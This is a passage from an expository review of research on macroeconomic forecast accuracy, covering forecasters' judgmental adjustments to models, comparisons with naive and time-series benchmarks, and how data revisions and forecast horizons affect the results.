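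Most of the weights were nevertheless below 1. One quarter ahead, McNees found 32 weights below 1 and 13 above it that differed from 1 at a 50% confidence level. At four quarters the counts were 34 and 14, and at eight quarters 33 and 17. The fourth forecaster was an exception at the longer horizons, with more weights above 1 than below. The 50% standard is very lax, since about half the weights would pass it by luck even if every true weight were 1. But luck alone would put about as many weights above 1 as below, so the imbalance is better evidence than the number of weights that passed. McNees adds that the weights below 1 dominate overwhelmingly at a 90% standard.

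We would expect a weight below 1 if a forecaster acts on every hunch in full. Suppose that half the variation in the adjustments reflects real information and the other half is noise unrelated to the outcome. The best weight is then one-half, and adjusting in full gains nothing over the model. McNees linked this overadjustment to what the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called "the major error of intuitive prediction", giving too much weight to the particular case and too little to the general pattern. He thought his evidence strengthened theirs, because the forecasters he studied were trained professionals who had reason to do their best and eventually learned the outcome. He also allowed that forecasters may sometimes have aims other than accuracy.

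### How strong the evidence is

The 841 forecasts span about three years, 11 to 13 quarters for each forecaster. If all 841 were independent, the standard error on a share near one-half would be 1.7 percentage points, and 62% would be seven standard errors above 50%. McNees's significance tests rely on the number of forecasts in the same way.

The forecasts are not independent, because about 70 of them come from each quarter. Nominal GNP is real GNP multiplied by the deflator, consumption is the largest part of GNP, and imports rise when spending rises. The four forecasters also followed the same news. If the economy was unexpectedly strong in one quarter and all four had raised their forecasts, dozens of adjustments would succeed together.

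Even a correlation of only 0.1 between any two successes in the same quarter would raise the variance of the share by a factor of about 1 + 69 × 0.1, or 7.9, and the standard error to 4.8 points. The 62% would still be about 2.5 standard errors above one-half, so the finding that adjustment helped one quarter ahead probably holds. But the 54% of adjustments that were too aggressive would be less than one standard error above one-half, and so no longer statistically distinguishable from it.

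The evidence for longer horizons is weaker still. The sample has only four to six forecasts per forecaster for each variable at eight quarters ahead, and the forecast periods overlap, so the three years provide barely more than one independent test. McNees therefore applied no significance test to the longer horizons. The period also contained no recession. The four organizations shared their records voluntarily, and organizations with poor records may have been less willing to take part.

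### Assumptions about the outside world

Fildes and Stekler set out how errors in the assumptions about outside conditions, such as oil prices, combine with the model's errors and the forecaster's adjustments. Write *Y* for the outcome, *X* for the true outside conditions, *X̂* for the conditions the forecaster assumed, and *Ad* for the adjustments. The model's output is *f*, so the published forecast is *f(X̂, Ad)*. The forecast error is then

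Y − f(X̂, Ad) = [Y − f(X, 0)] − [f(X, Ad) − f(X, 0)] + [f(X, Ad) − f(X̂, Ad)]

The brackets on the right are the model error, the contribution of the adjustments, and the contribution of errors in the assumed conditions. Suppose growth turns out to be 3.0%. With the true oil price and no adjustment, the model gives 2.0%, so the model error is 1.0 percentage point. The forecaster's adjustment would raise the forecast to 2.6%, reducing the error by 0.6 points. But the forecaster assumed too high an oil price, which lowered the forecast by 0.4 points to the published 2.2%. The forecast error is therefore 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.8 points.

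The formula does not cleanly separate the forecaster's contribution from the model's, because forecasters also choose the assumed conditions. Fildes and Stekler report that model builders use these assumptions to steer the forecast. When researchers replaced the assumptions with the true values, forecasts often became less accurate. A forecaster who thinks the model is too pessimistic can add half a point to consumer spending or assume lower oil prices. Under the formula, the first choice counts as judgment and the second as an error in outside conditions. A forecaster may also make an adjustment only to offset an assumption they distrust. McNees's test uses the same assumptions in both forecasts, so any judgment in them counts towards the model.

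This also affects how to read Nelson's 1972 result. His test gave the large model the true outside values, which may have hurt its forecasts rather than helped them if forecasters' assumptions partly correct for a model's faults.

### Britain and Michigan

British researchers could separate the effects of models, assumptions and adjustments because the Macroeconomic Modelling Bureau archived all three alongside forecasting groups' original forecasts. Wallis and Whitley (1991), in *Sources of error in forecasts and expectations*, used this archive to study four independent groups' forecasts for the UK economy over a then-recent four-year period. The forecasters' adjustments contributed substantially to accuracy. The published forecasts usually beat the models rerun afterwards with actual outside conditions and no adjustments, which Wallis and Whitley took as a sign that the models were partly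 wrong. *The role of judgement in macroeconomic forecasting* (Turner, 1990), a smaller study of UK forecasts from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research and the London Business School, found that adjustments sometimes had a major effect.

Wallis and Whitley attributed much of the gain to adjustments that correct the model's error at the start of the forecast. An add-factor that makes the forecast start from a variable's actual level requires some knowledge of recent data but little foresight. It also protects against a structural break, a lasting change in the economy that the model's equations do not yet reflect, because it offsets the resulting error even if nobody has identified what caused the change.

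A formula can replace some of this judgment. Mestre and McAdam (2011), in *Is forecasting with large models informative?*, tested several ways of carrying recent errors forward in a large model of the euro area and found that simple mechanical corrections had a significant effect on accuracy. Comparing a forecaster with a model that lacks such corrections therefore credits judgment with something a formula could have supplied. McNees's mechanical forecasts already included a correction for recent errors, so his 62% comes from a tougher test of judgment than a comparison with an uncorrected model.

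For the United States, Donihue (1993), in *Evaluating the role judgment plays in forecast accuracy*, used records from the Michigan Quarterly Econometric Model that isolated the effect of judgment. Fildes and Stekler report that he also found that adjustments reduced forecast errors. At least some of the accuracy in Michigan's long record against simple averages therefore came from the staff, not from the model alone.

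Clements (1995), in *Rationality and the Role of Judgement in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, also found that adjustments tended to improve accuracy, but he found no evidence that they made forecasts more or less rational. A forecast is rational if its errors could not have been predicted from the information available when it was made. Forecasters might also revise their views in small steps to avoid looking erratic, so that each revision would help predict the next. Clements saw little sign of this in the published forecasts.

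He did find that adjusting the equations' constant terms made the model's forecasts vary less over time and changed the trade-off they implied between output and inflation. A reader who uses a published forecast to judge how much output would be lost by cutting inflation is therefore relying partly on the forecaster's opinion. Fildes and Stekler note that different organizations' adjusted forecasts lie closer together than their models' unadjusted ones. This fits Litterman's suspicion that commercial services moved extreme forecasts towards the consensus.

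### Dutch official forecasts

The largest body of newer work concerns the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB), which makes official forecasts with a model of more than 1,000 equations. The CPB had not stored the model's unadjusted forecasts, so Franses, Kranendonk and Lanser (*One model and various experts*, 2011) re-created those for 1997 to 2008 by re-running earlier versions of the model. The CPB's experts had changed every forecast, and the published versions were far more accurate, particularly at short horizons. McNees also found that adjustments helped more at short horizons, with other models and in another decade.

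The Dutch data also suggest why the experts did so well. The model's forecasts of a range of variables were biased, meaning too high or too low on average, and the experts' versions were more often unbiased. The experts adjusted upwards more often than downwards, and the size of their changes depended on the model's forecast. These patterns make the changes partly predictable, and the predictable part could in principle be built into the model, for example by adding half a point to a forecast that is half a point too low year after year. Some of the experts' advantage may therefore come from correcting errors that could have been fixed in the model. McNees noted more generally that adjustments help most when the forecaster is especially astute or the model especially poor.

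*On the optimality of expert-adjusted forecasts* (Kranendonk and Franses, 2007), an earlier study of ten CPB variables, found that adjustment brought forecasts closer to the outcomes for almost all of them. Adjustment made little difference to the results of a test of forecast optimality that does not assume forecasters want to minimize squared errors.

Franses (2014), in *Evaluating CPB's Forecasts*, then compared the adjusted forecasts for 1971 to 2007 with those of simple AR models that used real-time data. The CPB was significantly more accurate for seven of the ten variables. But for four of the ten, combining its forecasts with those of the AR models gave significantly better results than using the CPB's alone, so the large model and its experts had missed some information in the variables' own past. Franses suggested that the staff might do better to adjust forecasts from simple models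 instead of the large one. His comparison does not test that idea, because nobody had recorded expert adjustments to a simple model.

### When only the published forecast survives

Few such studies exist because few organizations publish their models' forecasts. Franses (2021), in *Modeling Judgment in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, notes that neither the SPF nor the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes the underlying model forecasts. In his example from the 2008–09 recession, a panel of more than 20 banks and institutes predicted in June 2008, on average, that US output would grow by 1.7% in 2009. By November the average forecast was −0.6%, and the outcome was −2.8%. Without the model forecasts, we can't tell whether the models, the people adjusting them, or both were wrong.

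Franses and de Bruijn (2015), in *Benchmarking judgmentally adjusted forecasts*, tried to estimate the missing model forecast. They assumed that an expert's adjustment is unrelated to the model's forecast, although Franses and his colleagues had found that the two were related at the CPB. They then inferred a "best model" forecast from the published figures and the outcomes. For the IMF's forecasts of US growth from 1991 to 2013, the published forecast was more accurate than both this estimate and a no-change forecast in 27% of years. For a Dutch indicator of current GDP growth, the figure was 21% of quarters. Many of these successes came early in recoveries, including 2002 to 2005 in the United States and late 2009 in the Netherlands, though the Dutch list also includes the first three quarters of 2008, when growth was falling. The estimate is hard to beat because its formula uses the outcome,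 which no real model could have known.

Van Dijk and Franses worked out how a consensus forecast can beat the average of its members' models even if every member's judgment makes that member's own forecast worse. Suppose that two models have unrelated errors with a variance of 1, and that a different expert adjusts each one badly, raising the variance of each published error to 1.1. If the adjustments are unrelated, averaging the two published forecasts gives an error variance of 0.55, worse than the 0.50 from averaging the models. But if one expert tends to raise a forecast when the other lowers theirs, the bad adjustments partly cancel while the useful information in each remains. The average of the experts beats the average of the models once the covariance between their adjustments falls below −0.1.

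## What did Fildes and Stekler conclude from three decades of studies?

By the late 1990s economists had published dozens of comparisons like McNees's, covering different forecasters, countries and years, and the results did not all agree. Robert Fildes, a management scientist at Lancaster University, and Herman Stekler, an economist at George Washington University, surveyed these studies to work out what they showed overall. They circulated the survey as a working paper in 1999, and the *Journal of Macroeconomics* published it in 2002.

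The survey covers short-run forecasts of output growth and inflation in the United States and the United Kingdom, with some evidence from other rich countries. It leaves out interest and exchange rates, apart from a remark that forecasts of them were typically no better than those of time-series models. For the United States, Fildes and Stekler relied mainly on evaluations Zarnowitz and McNees had published over 30 years. For Britain, they used studies of the Treasury and of the research institutes that ran large models, and added their own tabulation of forecasts the Treasury had collected. They reviewed the studies without pooling the results statistically.

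Fildes and Stekler concluded that almost all published forecasts beat naive rules. Time-series models were much harder to beat. Their errors were about as large as those of the survey panel and of structural models, whose equations come from economic theory, and were sometimes smaller.

### Forecasts against naive rules

All the US forecasts in the evaluations by McNees and Zarnowitz had a Theil's U below 1, so their RMSEs were smaller than a naive rule's. Some of the values were close to or above 0.9, and most studies did not test whether the difference could be due to luck. A rough calculation suggests that it often could. With 40 independent forecasts and a correlation of 0.8 between the forecaster's errors and the naive rule's, the standard error of U is about 0.09, so a U of 0.9 is only about one standard error below 1.

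Fildes and Stekler reproduce more detailed evidence for Britain from a 1998 article in which Chris Melliss and Rod Whittaker evaluated the UK Treasury's forecasts for 1971 to 1996. The errors are in percentage points at annual rates, and each forecast covers the whole span from its starting point.

| Span of forecast | GDP: MAE | GDP: U | Inflation: MAE | Inflation: U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 2.72 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.31 |
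| 2 quarters | 1.90 | 0.87 | 1.58 | 0.41 |
| 4 quarters | 1.45 | 0.73 | 1.95 | 0.60 |
| 8 quarters | 1.32 | 0.80 | 2.73 | 0.69 |
| Second year alone | – | – | 3.51 | 1.19 |
| 12 quarters | 1.39 | 0.90 | – | – |

The Treasury did worse than the naive rule at forecasting GDP growth over a single quarter. Its advantage was largest over a year and shrank over longer periods. US forecast errors show the same pattern. Fildes and Stekler suggest this is because forecasters capture the trend over several quarters but not the quarterly movements around it, which partly cancel out over a longer span.

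For inflation, the Treasury's advantage was greatest at one quarter and declined as the span grew. Its U over eight quarters was 0.69, but that success came entirely from the first year. For the second year alone, its errors were 19% larger than the naive rule's.

The GDP and inflation columns probably use different naive rules. Dividing the MAE by U gives a rough estimate of the naive rule's error. For GDP over four quarters it is 2.0 points, close to the average absolute change in GDP of 2.1% a year, which would have been the average error of a zero-growth forecast. For inflation it is about 3.3 points, far below average inflation of 8.5%, so the rule cannot have been zero inflation and was probably a repeat of the latest inflation rate. Zero growth is an easy benchmark to beat for output over a year, which makes the Treasury's 0.73 less impressive and its loss at one quarter more striking.

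Fildes and Stekler's own tabulation compares groups of British forecasters at the time of the March budget. Dividing each group's MAE by that of a naive forecast gives these ratios:

| MAE ratio to a naive forecast | GDP, 1986–90 | GDP, 1990–98 | Inflation, 1986–90 | Inflation, 1990–98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Treasury | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| City of London firms, average | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
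| Independent institutes, average | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

Every group beat the benchmark in every period, though the City firms only barely did so on inflation in the late 1980s. From 1993 the Treasury forecast only a version of the retail price index that excludes mortgage interest, so its last figure is not quite comparable with the others. The samples are also smaller than the number of forecasters suggests. Nearly everyone erred in the same direction in most years, so nine years of forecasts give little more than nine independent observations. In 1990–92, for example, about 90% of the forecasters predicted too much growth, even though they used different models and held different theories.

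Other research groups did about as well as the Treasury. For four British modeling groups that Ken Holden and John Thompson studied in 1997, U averaged 0.79 for GDP and 0.56 for inflation, but the GDP values were close to 1 for forecasts more than a year ahead. Terence Burns, a senior economic adviser to the British government, had compared the Treasury with six US forecasters for 1976 to 1983. For growth over four quarters, the ratio of MAE to that of a no-change forecast was 0.54 for the Americans and 0.55 for the Treasury. Critics were attacking the Treasury's record at the time, but Burns concluded that forecasters in the two countries were about equally accurate.

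Two studies in the survey do not fit the first part of the verdict. In 1980, James Cicarelli and Jack Narayan tested eleven econometric models on part of the 1970s and found that a rule predicting the same change as in the previous period beat them. Fildes and Stekler mention this only in a footnote, although their summary says that all the model-based forecasts outperformed naive models. Ash, Smyth and Heravi (1998) tested whether forecasts by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) correctly predicted the direction of change. Few of the OECD's forecasts of gross national product 12 or 18 months ahead would have given users a reason to change their minds about the direction. On that test, the forecasts were not significantly better than assuming no change.

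### Forecasts against time-series models

The second step rests on a smaller set of studies, which used different benchmarks and gave them different amounts of help. In *Defining and Improving the Accuracy of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lupoletti and Webb (1984) built a VAR with five variables: real GNP, the GNP deflator, the Treasury bill rate, the monetary base (currency and bank reserves) and capacity utilization (the share of industry's productive capacity in use). Each equation had a constant and six past quarters of every variable, for a total of 31 coefficients, with no Bayesian prior to constrain them. They re-estimated the model every quarter and compared its forecasts for 1970 to 1983 with those of Chase, Data Resources and Wharton.

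The VAR was substantially less accurate than the services one quarter ahead, and possibly two. At four and six quarters, its RMSE lay between those of the best and worst services for every variable except real GNP, on which all three services beat it over the full period. The VAR did worst on output in the early 1970s, when the government imposed and then removed wage and price controls and oil prices rose sharply. Unlike the model, forecasters could allow for such events by hand. But from 1980 to 1983 the VAR forecast real GNP better than any of the services at four and six quarters, as did Litterman's model.

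The comparison favored the VAR because it started from the official, revised GNP figure for the latest quarter, whereas the services usually published at the end of a quarter, before the government had released that quarter's GNP. Fildes and Stekler point out that this makes the VAR's losses at short horizons more telling. Lupoletti and Webb checked the effect of the revisions by replacing the latest quarter's data with the figures first released. The VAR's typical error four quarters ahead rose from 2.8 to 3.0 points for real GNP, but fell from 2.1 to 1.4 for the deflator and from 2.8 to 1.9 for the bill rate. Revised data therefore gave the model no consistent advantage, although the check left the older quarters in their revised form.

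Hindsight may have mattered more. Lupoletti and Webb switched from one measure of money to another because they suspected that recent financial deregulation had distorted the first. They added capacity utilization after seeing that an earlier version's errors seemed to follow the business cycle. Both changes improved the forecasts, but a forecaster in 1970 could not have known the reasons for making them.

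Fildes and Stekler also report that the ASA/NBER survey, the forerunner of today's SPF, was about as accurate over its long record as Nelson's ARIMA benchmark and several VARs. Zarnowitz and Braun, who made the comparison, described the survey's performance more favorably. They found that its group forecasts and at least half of its individual forecasters beat Bayesian VARs in most cases, and that the ARIMA models were generally the weakest.

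The two accounts are compatible if the panel usually won by a small margin. Zarnowitz reported in *Has Macro-Forecasting Failed?* that forecasters had smaller RMSEs than four simple rules, including a historical average and an autoregressive model. He found only small margins against VARs, and the results were mixed when he split the period. Small margins matter to a firm that could run a VAR itself at little cost. But the VARs in the Zarnowitz and Braun study used data that forecasters did not have at the time, so the comparison may understate the panel's advantage.

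### International and British comparisons

In *BVAR Forecasts of the World Economy*, Artis and Zhang tested the forecasts in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* against BVARs for 1980 to 1987. The IMF's staff had some information about the current year when they forecast it, so Artis and Zhang ran the BVARs a second time with an extra quarter of data. Fildes and Stekler summarize the results by counting the G-7 countries (the seven largest rich economies) for which the BVAR was more accurate than the IMF.

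| Countries out of seven where the BVAR won | Current year, BVAR | Current year, BVAR with extra quarter | Year ahead, BVAR | Year ahead, BVAR with extra quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Inflation | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The BVAR won 8 of the 28 comparisons without the extra quarter and 13 with it. Much of the IMF's advantage therefore came from knowing what had happened in the first months of the year. Most of the change is in current-year inflation, where the BVAR went from winning in two countries to winning in five. However, the BVARs used revised data, which the IMF's staff could not have seen. The sample has only eight years, and growth and inflation in the seven countries tend to move together, so the 28 comparisons contain much less information than 28 independent ones would. The counts also don't measure the size of each win. Artis and Zhang reported significant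 gains from BVARs, but they were comparing them with other time-series models as well as with the IMF.

Arnold Zellner, a Bayesian statistician, and his colleagues tried to build a better benchmark. In two papers, from 1987 and 1989, they started with an autoregressive model of each country's annual growth, added other variables, and let the coefficients change over time. They estimated the model with data from many OECD countries. Pooling the data helps because each country has only a few decades of annual figures, which makes its own estimates imprecise. Pulling those estimates towards the group average reduces the effect of chance.

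Each of these steps improved the model's accuracy, and the final version beat the OECD's own forecasts a year ahead. Fildes and Stekler doubt that the comparison was quite fair, because the model started from the current year's actual growth rate, in revised data, while the OECD's forecasters had only preliminary estimates of it. Zellner's group therefore showed that a simple model could be much better than a plain AR, but not that it would have beaten the OECD in real time.

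In Britain the time-series models did less well against the forecasters. In 1985 J. A. Longbottom and Sean Holly compared ARIMA models with the London Business School's model for the 1970s. The School's model was better on growth and inflation, and the ARIMA models on other variables. Kenneth Wallis found in 1989 that VARs were not clearly superior to structural models. In 1990 Holden and Albert Broomhead showed that BVARs generally did better than VARs without a prior. In a 1997 comparison with several British models, Holden found few cases where even the BVARs had smaller errors or better predicted the direction of change.

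Holden also found that the BVAR forecasts improved the econometric ones when he combined the two, even though they were usually less accurate on their own. Economists look for this with an encompassing test, which regresses the outcome on both forecasts:

outcome = a + b₁ × (structural forecast) + b₂ × (BVAR forecast) + error

If a and b₂ are zero and b₁ is 1, the structural forecast already contains all the useful information in the BVAR forecast. If b₂ is above zero, the structural forecasters missed something. Fildes and Stekler presume that in Holden's case the forecasters missed the timing of the variables' movements, which VARs take directly from past data.

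The test can also favor a structural model, at least at short horizons. In 1990 Ray Fair and Robert Shiller applied a version of it to an early form of Fair's model. They found that the model's forecasts contained all the useful information in a range of time-series forecasts when predicting one quarter ahead, but not when predicting four quarters ahead.

Fildes and Stekler concluded that time-series models were competitive benchmarks, useful for judging other forecasts even where they might not be the best way to forecast. This is a cautious reading of the studies. Most of them used revised data for the benchmark, which probably made it look more accurate, while the forecasters often had more information about the current quarter than the benchmark used. These two effects bias the comparison in opposite directions, and only a study that gives both sides the same data can separate them.

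### Why they still favored judgment

Fildes and Stekler recommended that forecasters keep adjusting their models by hand because they found that adjustments made the models more accurate. They write in their abstract that the evidence "unequivocally favors such interventions", but they are more guarded in the body of the survey. There they report that McNees, Zarnowitz and Fair found the evidence weakly in favor of adjustments, which were often too large. They found stronger support in British work by Wallis and in Donihue's study of the Michigan model.

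Their explanation relies on work by the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry, who argued that good models suddenly forecast badly mainly because the average level or trend of a variable shifts. After such a shift, a model that describes the past well keeps predicting a return to the old average and repeating the same error, while a cruder model that starts from the latest figures recovers quickly.

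Suppose that quarterly growth varies randomly around a fixed average, with a standard deviation of σ, and that the average then falls by an amount *d*. Once the change has happened, the forecasts have these mean squared errors:

- a model that still uses the old average: σ² + d²
- a same-change rule: 2σ²
- the model, corrected by the average of its last four errors: 1.25σ²

The same-change rule is flexible, but it copies last quarter's random movement into the next forecast. If σ is 2 percentage points and *d* is 1.5, the RMSE is 2.5 for the old model, 2.8 for the same-change rule and 2.2 for the corrected model. The old model beats the same-change rule even though it is wrong about the average. The correction lowers the RMSE whenever *d* is more than half of σ, whereas the same-change rule beats the uncorrected model only if *d* is larger than σ.

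Forecasters' adjustments often work like the third method, even if forecasters explain them by citing particular events. This is one reason adjusted forecasts beat mechanical ones and simple time-series models did so well against unadjusted structural models. Fildes and Stekler wanted more research on how to combine judgment with models, including ways to record forecasters' knowledge and remove its biases.

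### A disappointing record

Diebold's history of the subject had ended hopefully. He saw the large models' failures in the 1970s as the start of a productive period in which economists improved their theory and statistical methods. He expected further gains from dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models, which derive the path of the economy from the decisions of households and firms facing random shocks.

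Fildes and Stekler concluded that the record was "disappointing" and that economists had already explored the direction Diebold recommended "without noticeable returns". Economists had added energy supply to their models after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and people's expectations after Lucas's criticism. If these changes had improved forecasting, errors should have fallen relative to a suitable benchmark. The evidence was mixed. McNees found that Michigan's annual forecasts improved steadily, but Zarnowitz and Braun reached no clear conclusion about the survey panel. In Britain, Burns saw progress up to the mid-1980s, while Melliss saw signs of decline soon afterwards. Lars-Erik Öller and Bharat Barot found no improvement in 13 European countries once they allowed for how variable growth had been.

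Fildes and Stekler's own discussion of judgment weakens the argument. They observe that a model's record is hard to separate from the skill of the people running it. Published forecasts might have stayed equally accurate while the models improved, if better models merely replaced adjustments that forecasters had made by hand. Accuracy might also have stayed the same because the economy became harder to predict. Most of the studies that looked for progress divided the errors by the variability of the outcomes, which is only a rough measure of difficulty. Fildes and Stekler recommend comparing forecasts with a time-series model instead, but few of the studies had done so over a long enough period.

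The record up to 1999 could not refute Diebold's forecast about the new theoretical models, because it concerned later years. But the survey showed that the profession had put little effort into learning from its errors. Fildes and Stekler proposed a history of particular forecasting failures, in which researchers would run old and new models through each episode to find out what had gone wrong. They also wanted better methods of recognizing structural changes as they happen, and faster, more reliable data. Such work was hard to finance. The agency that funded Britain's Macroeconomic Modelling Bureau, whose archive Wallis and Whitley had used, did not pay the bureau to examine the main forecasters' records, because the agency thought the subject would be of limited academic interest.

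Companies were less dissatisfied with the forecasts than Fildes and Stekler were. Surveys of British firms in 1987 and 1994 found that most thought the forecasts useful, though somewhat fewer were satisfied in the second survey. The firms cared about accuracy, but they cared more about getting a forecast of the right variable at the right horizon. Gordon Leitch and Ernest Tanner had shown that interest rate forecasts could make money for traders even when they were less accurate than a naive rule. A trader may need to know only which way rates will move, whereas RMSE measures the size of the forecast errors. A forecaster can therefore have a larger average error than a benchmark and still be worth paying for, although Fildes and Stekler note that researchers had hardly tested this for forecasts of GNP.

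### Data revisions, significance and theory

The journal printed Fildes and Stekler's article with comments from several economists, including Zellner and Clements, whose research the article discussed. Croushore (2002) also commented, in *Comments on 'The state of macroeconomic forecasting'*, and Fildes and Stekler (2002) answered the commentators together in the three-page *Reply to the comments on 'The state of macroeconomic forecasting'*.

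Part of the survey's evidence depends on how researchers handle data revisions. The working paper shows how much revisions can change a forecaster's score by citing three evaluations by McNees of the same US forecasts, for the second quarter of 1971 to the end of 1976. The mean absolute error for real GNP growth was 1.86 points when measured against the data available in 1976, but 1.55 points, or 17% lower, against the 1985 version. The error for inflation fell by a similar proportion. In Britain, later revisions raised estimates of growth, which made forecasters who had predicted too little look worse. Zarnowitz preferred to score forecasts against early figures because he thought nobody should have to predict how statisticians will revise the data.

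The data that go into the benchmark are as much of a problem as the choice of figures for scoring. Fildes and Stekler warn about this in individual studies but still count those studies as evidence that time-series models come close to professional forecasters. This is a reason to trust the comparison with naive rules, which use little past data, more than the comparison with VARs estimated on revised figures.

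Most of the comparisons also lacked significance tests, so Fildes and Stekler say they could not tell whether one set of forecasts was better than another. This is partly because most of the studies were done before the Diebold–Mariano test appeared in 1995. The lack of tests weakens both parts of their conclusion, since a U of 0.9 may not show that forecasters beat the naive rule, and similar errors in a short sample do not show that a VAR is as good as a forecaster.

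Fildes and Stekler judged theoretical improvements by whether they made forecasts more accurate, and found little sign that they had. Central banks and finance ministries also use models built on economic theory to estimate what would happen if they changed interest rates or taxes, which a same-change rule cannot do. Fildes and Stekler accept in a footnote that a structural model may remain useful for policy analysis even when a simpler model forecasts better.

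## How far ahead does the forecasters' advantage reach?

When a comparison scores cumulative growth, as McNees's did, a good estimate of the current quarter also improves the year-ahead score. Clements (2010), in *Why are survey forecasts superior to model forecasts?*, avoided this by scoring each quarter separately in a real-time test of the SPF.

He took the median forecast from every survey between the third quarter of 1981 and the fourth quarter of 2008, counting only panelists who had answered at least 12 surveys. His benchmark was an autoregressive (AR) model. For each survey, he re-estimated the model on all the quarterly data since 1947, as available at the time, and again chose how many past quarters to include. He scored both forecasts against the figures available two quarters after the quarter being forecast. His scores stop with the survey of the second quarter of 2007 because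 he needed outcomes for the full year ahead.

| MSFE ratio of the median SPF forecast to the AR model, by quarters ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Consumer spending | 0.74 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Business investment | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Residential investment | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Federal spending | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
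| State and local spending | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| GDP deflator | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| Consumer prices | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.02 |

The panel was more accurate than the model on all eight variables in the current quarter. Its RMSE for real GDP was 18% below the model's in that quarter (an MSFE ratio of 0.67), but only about 1.5% below four quarters ahead. For consumer prices, its RMSE was 36% lower in the current quarter and 1% higher a year ahead. On housing and on state and local spending, however, the panel kept a clear lead at every horizon.

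The panel's lead in forecasting GDP growth faded because its errors rose almost to the level of the model's. The model's MSFE was 0.29 for the current quarter and 0.30 for the quarter a year ahead. Quarterly growth has so little persistence that past growth gave the model little information even about the current quarter. The panel's MSFE was 0.20 for the current quarter, 0.28 for the next, and near 0.30 after that. Nobody could forecast growth several quarters ahead much better than its average, so a ratio close to 1 at those horizons reflects that limit as much as any failing of the panel.

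Stark's results for output from 1985 to 2007 are almost the same. Squaring the ratios of the panel's RMSE to an AR model's gives 0.65, 0.86, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.96 at the five horizons. Only the current-quarter lead was statistically significant on the Diebold–Mariano test. The panel's RMSE was 22% to 32% lower at every horizon than that of a rule that repeats last quarter's growth, but this isn't evidence that the panel could forecast growth a year ahead, because the rule is a poor benchmark.

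Even the current-quarter lead depends on whether forecasts are scored against the first published figures or later ones. The panel's RMSE for output was 1.40 percentage points when Stark used the first published figures and 1.92 points when he used the figures available in 2010. Its RMSE ratio to the AR model rose from 0.81 to 0.91, and chance could explain the smaller lead. Panelists seem to forecast the first estimate better than the revised one. Statisticians build the first estimate from incomplete data, some of which forecasters can see.

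The two studies disagree about the GDP deflator. From the third quarter ahead, the panel was less accurate than Clements's model, but its RMSE was 11% to 17% lower than that of Stark's model. The likely reason is that the models were estimated on different data. In 1985, Stark's 60-quarter window covered little except the high inflation of the 1970s and early 1980s, so his model would have forecast a return to a high average. Clements's model also used data from the 1950s and early 1960s, when inflation was mostly low. His forecast sample starts earlier too, in 1981. Neither author tested this explanation, but the contrast shows that the horizon at which an advantage disappears can depend on how the benchmark is estimated.

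### Do forecasters know more than the trend?

Forecasters could beat a model in the short run for two reasons. They may have a better idea of where the economy will settle than a model that returns to its past average. Or they may know about something temporary, such as an announced tax rise, that will push the economy off its path for a quarter or two. Clements examined both, using the panel's forecast for the same quarter a year later as its estimate of the trend. For inflation, that forecast fell from about 8% at the start of the period to about 2% at the end, while the model's year-ahead forecast changed little.

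For each survey, he measured how far the panel had revised its longer-range forecasts since the previous survey. For GDP, consumer spending, both kinds of private investment and federal spending, the panel's lead over the model in the current and next quarters combined tended to be larger after big revisions, though the regression estimates were statistically significant only for consumer and federal spending. He found no such link for the two price measures.

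Clements took this as evidence that forecasters can foresee changes in the economic environment, but the evidence is weak because the same news could produce both results. If January's figures are terrible, forecasters will cut both their forecast for the current quarter and their outlook for the year. Their advantage in the current quarter would then come from January's figures, even if their new outlook was no more accurate than the old one.

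Clements's other test concerns the path between last quarter's figure and the year-ahead forecast. Suppose growth was 2.0% last quarter and the panel expects 3.0% a year from now. A forecaster who knew only the trend would forecast growth of 2.0% to 3.0% for the quarters in between. A forecast below 2.0% "bucks the trend" because it moves away from the year-ahead value, and one above 3.0% "overshoots". Clements replaced each forecast that bucked the trend with last quarter's figure and each one that overshot with the year-ahead forecast, which are the closest values within the range. He left the other forecasts alone and compared the errors of the published and altered sets.

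The table applies the procedure to invented forecasts and outcomes.

| Quarters ahead | Published forecast | Type | Replacement | Outcome | Squared error, published | Squared error, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | Bucks the trend | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 2.4 | On the path | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3.4 | Overshoots | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 3.1 | Overshoots | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

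The published forecast beats the trend whenever growth falls on the forecast's side of the midpoint between them. In the first quarter, growth of 1.4% is below the midpoint of 1.6%, so the forecaster is right to expect a dip. In the third quarter, growth of 2.6% is below the midpoint of 3.2%, so the trend is more accurate.

When the panel was surveyed in late 2008, inflation in the previous quarter had been close to 7% at an annual rate, and the panel expected about 2% a year later. Its median forecast for the current quarter was below −3%, which overshot the trend by more than five points. Consumer prices fell steeply that quarter. That survey came too late to count in the scores, but Clements found that in ordinary times too, a quarter of the panel's current-quarter forecasts of GDP growth moved away from the trend and a fifth overshot it. The AR model's GDP forecasts almost never did either,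 because a simple AR forecast usually closes the gap to the average a little at a time.

He replaced the forecasts so that both versions would face the same quarters. Simply comparing accuracy on and off the path could make the departures look worse than they were, because forecasters may leave the path mainly in turbulent quarters, when any forecast would be poor. The next table gives the MSFE of the published median divided by its MSFE after the replacement, so a ratio below 1 means that leaving the path made the median more accurate.

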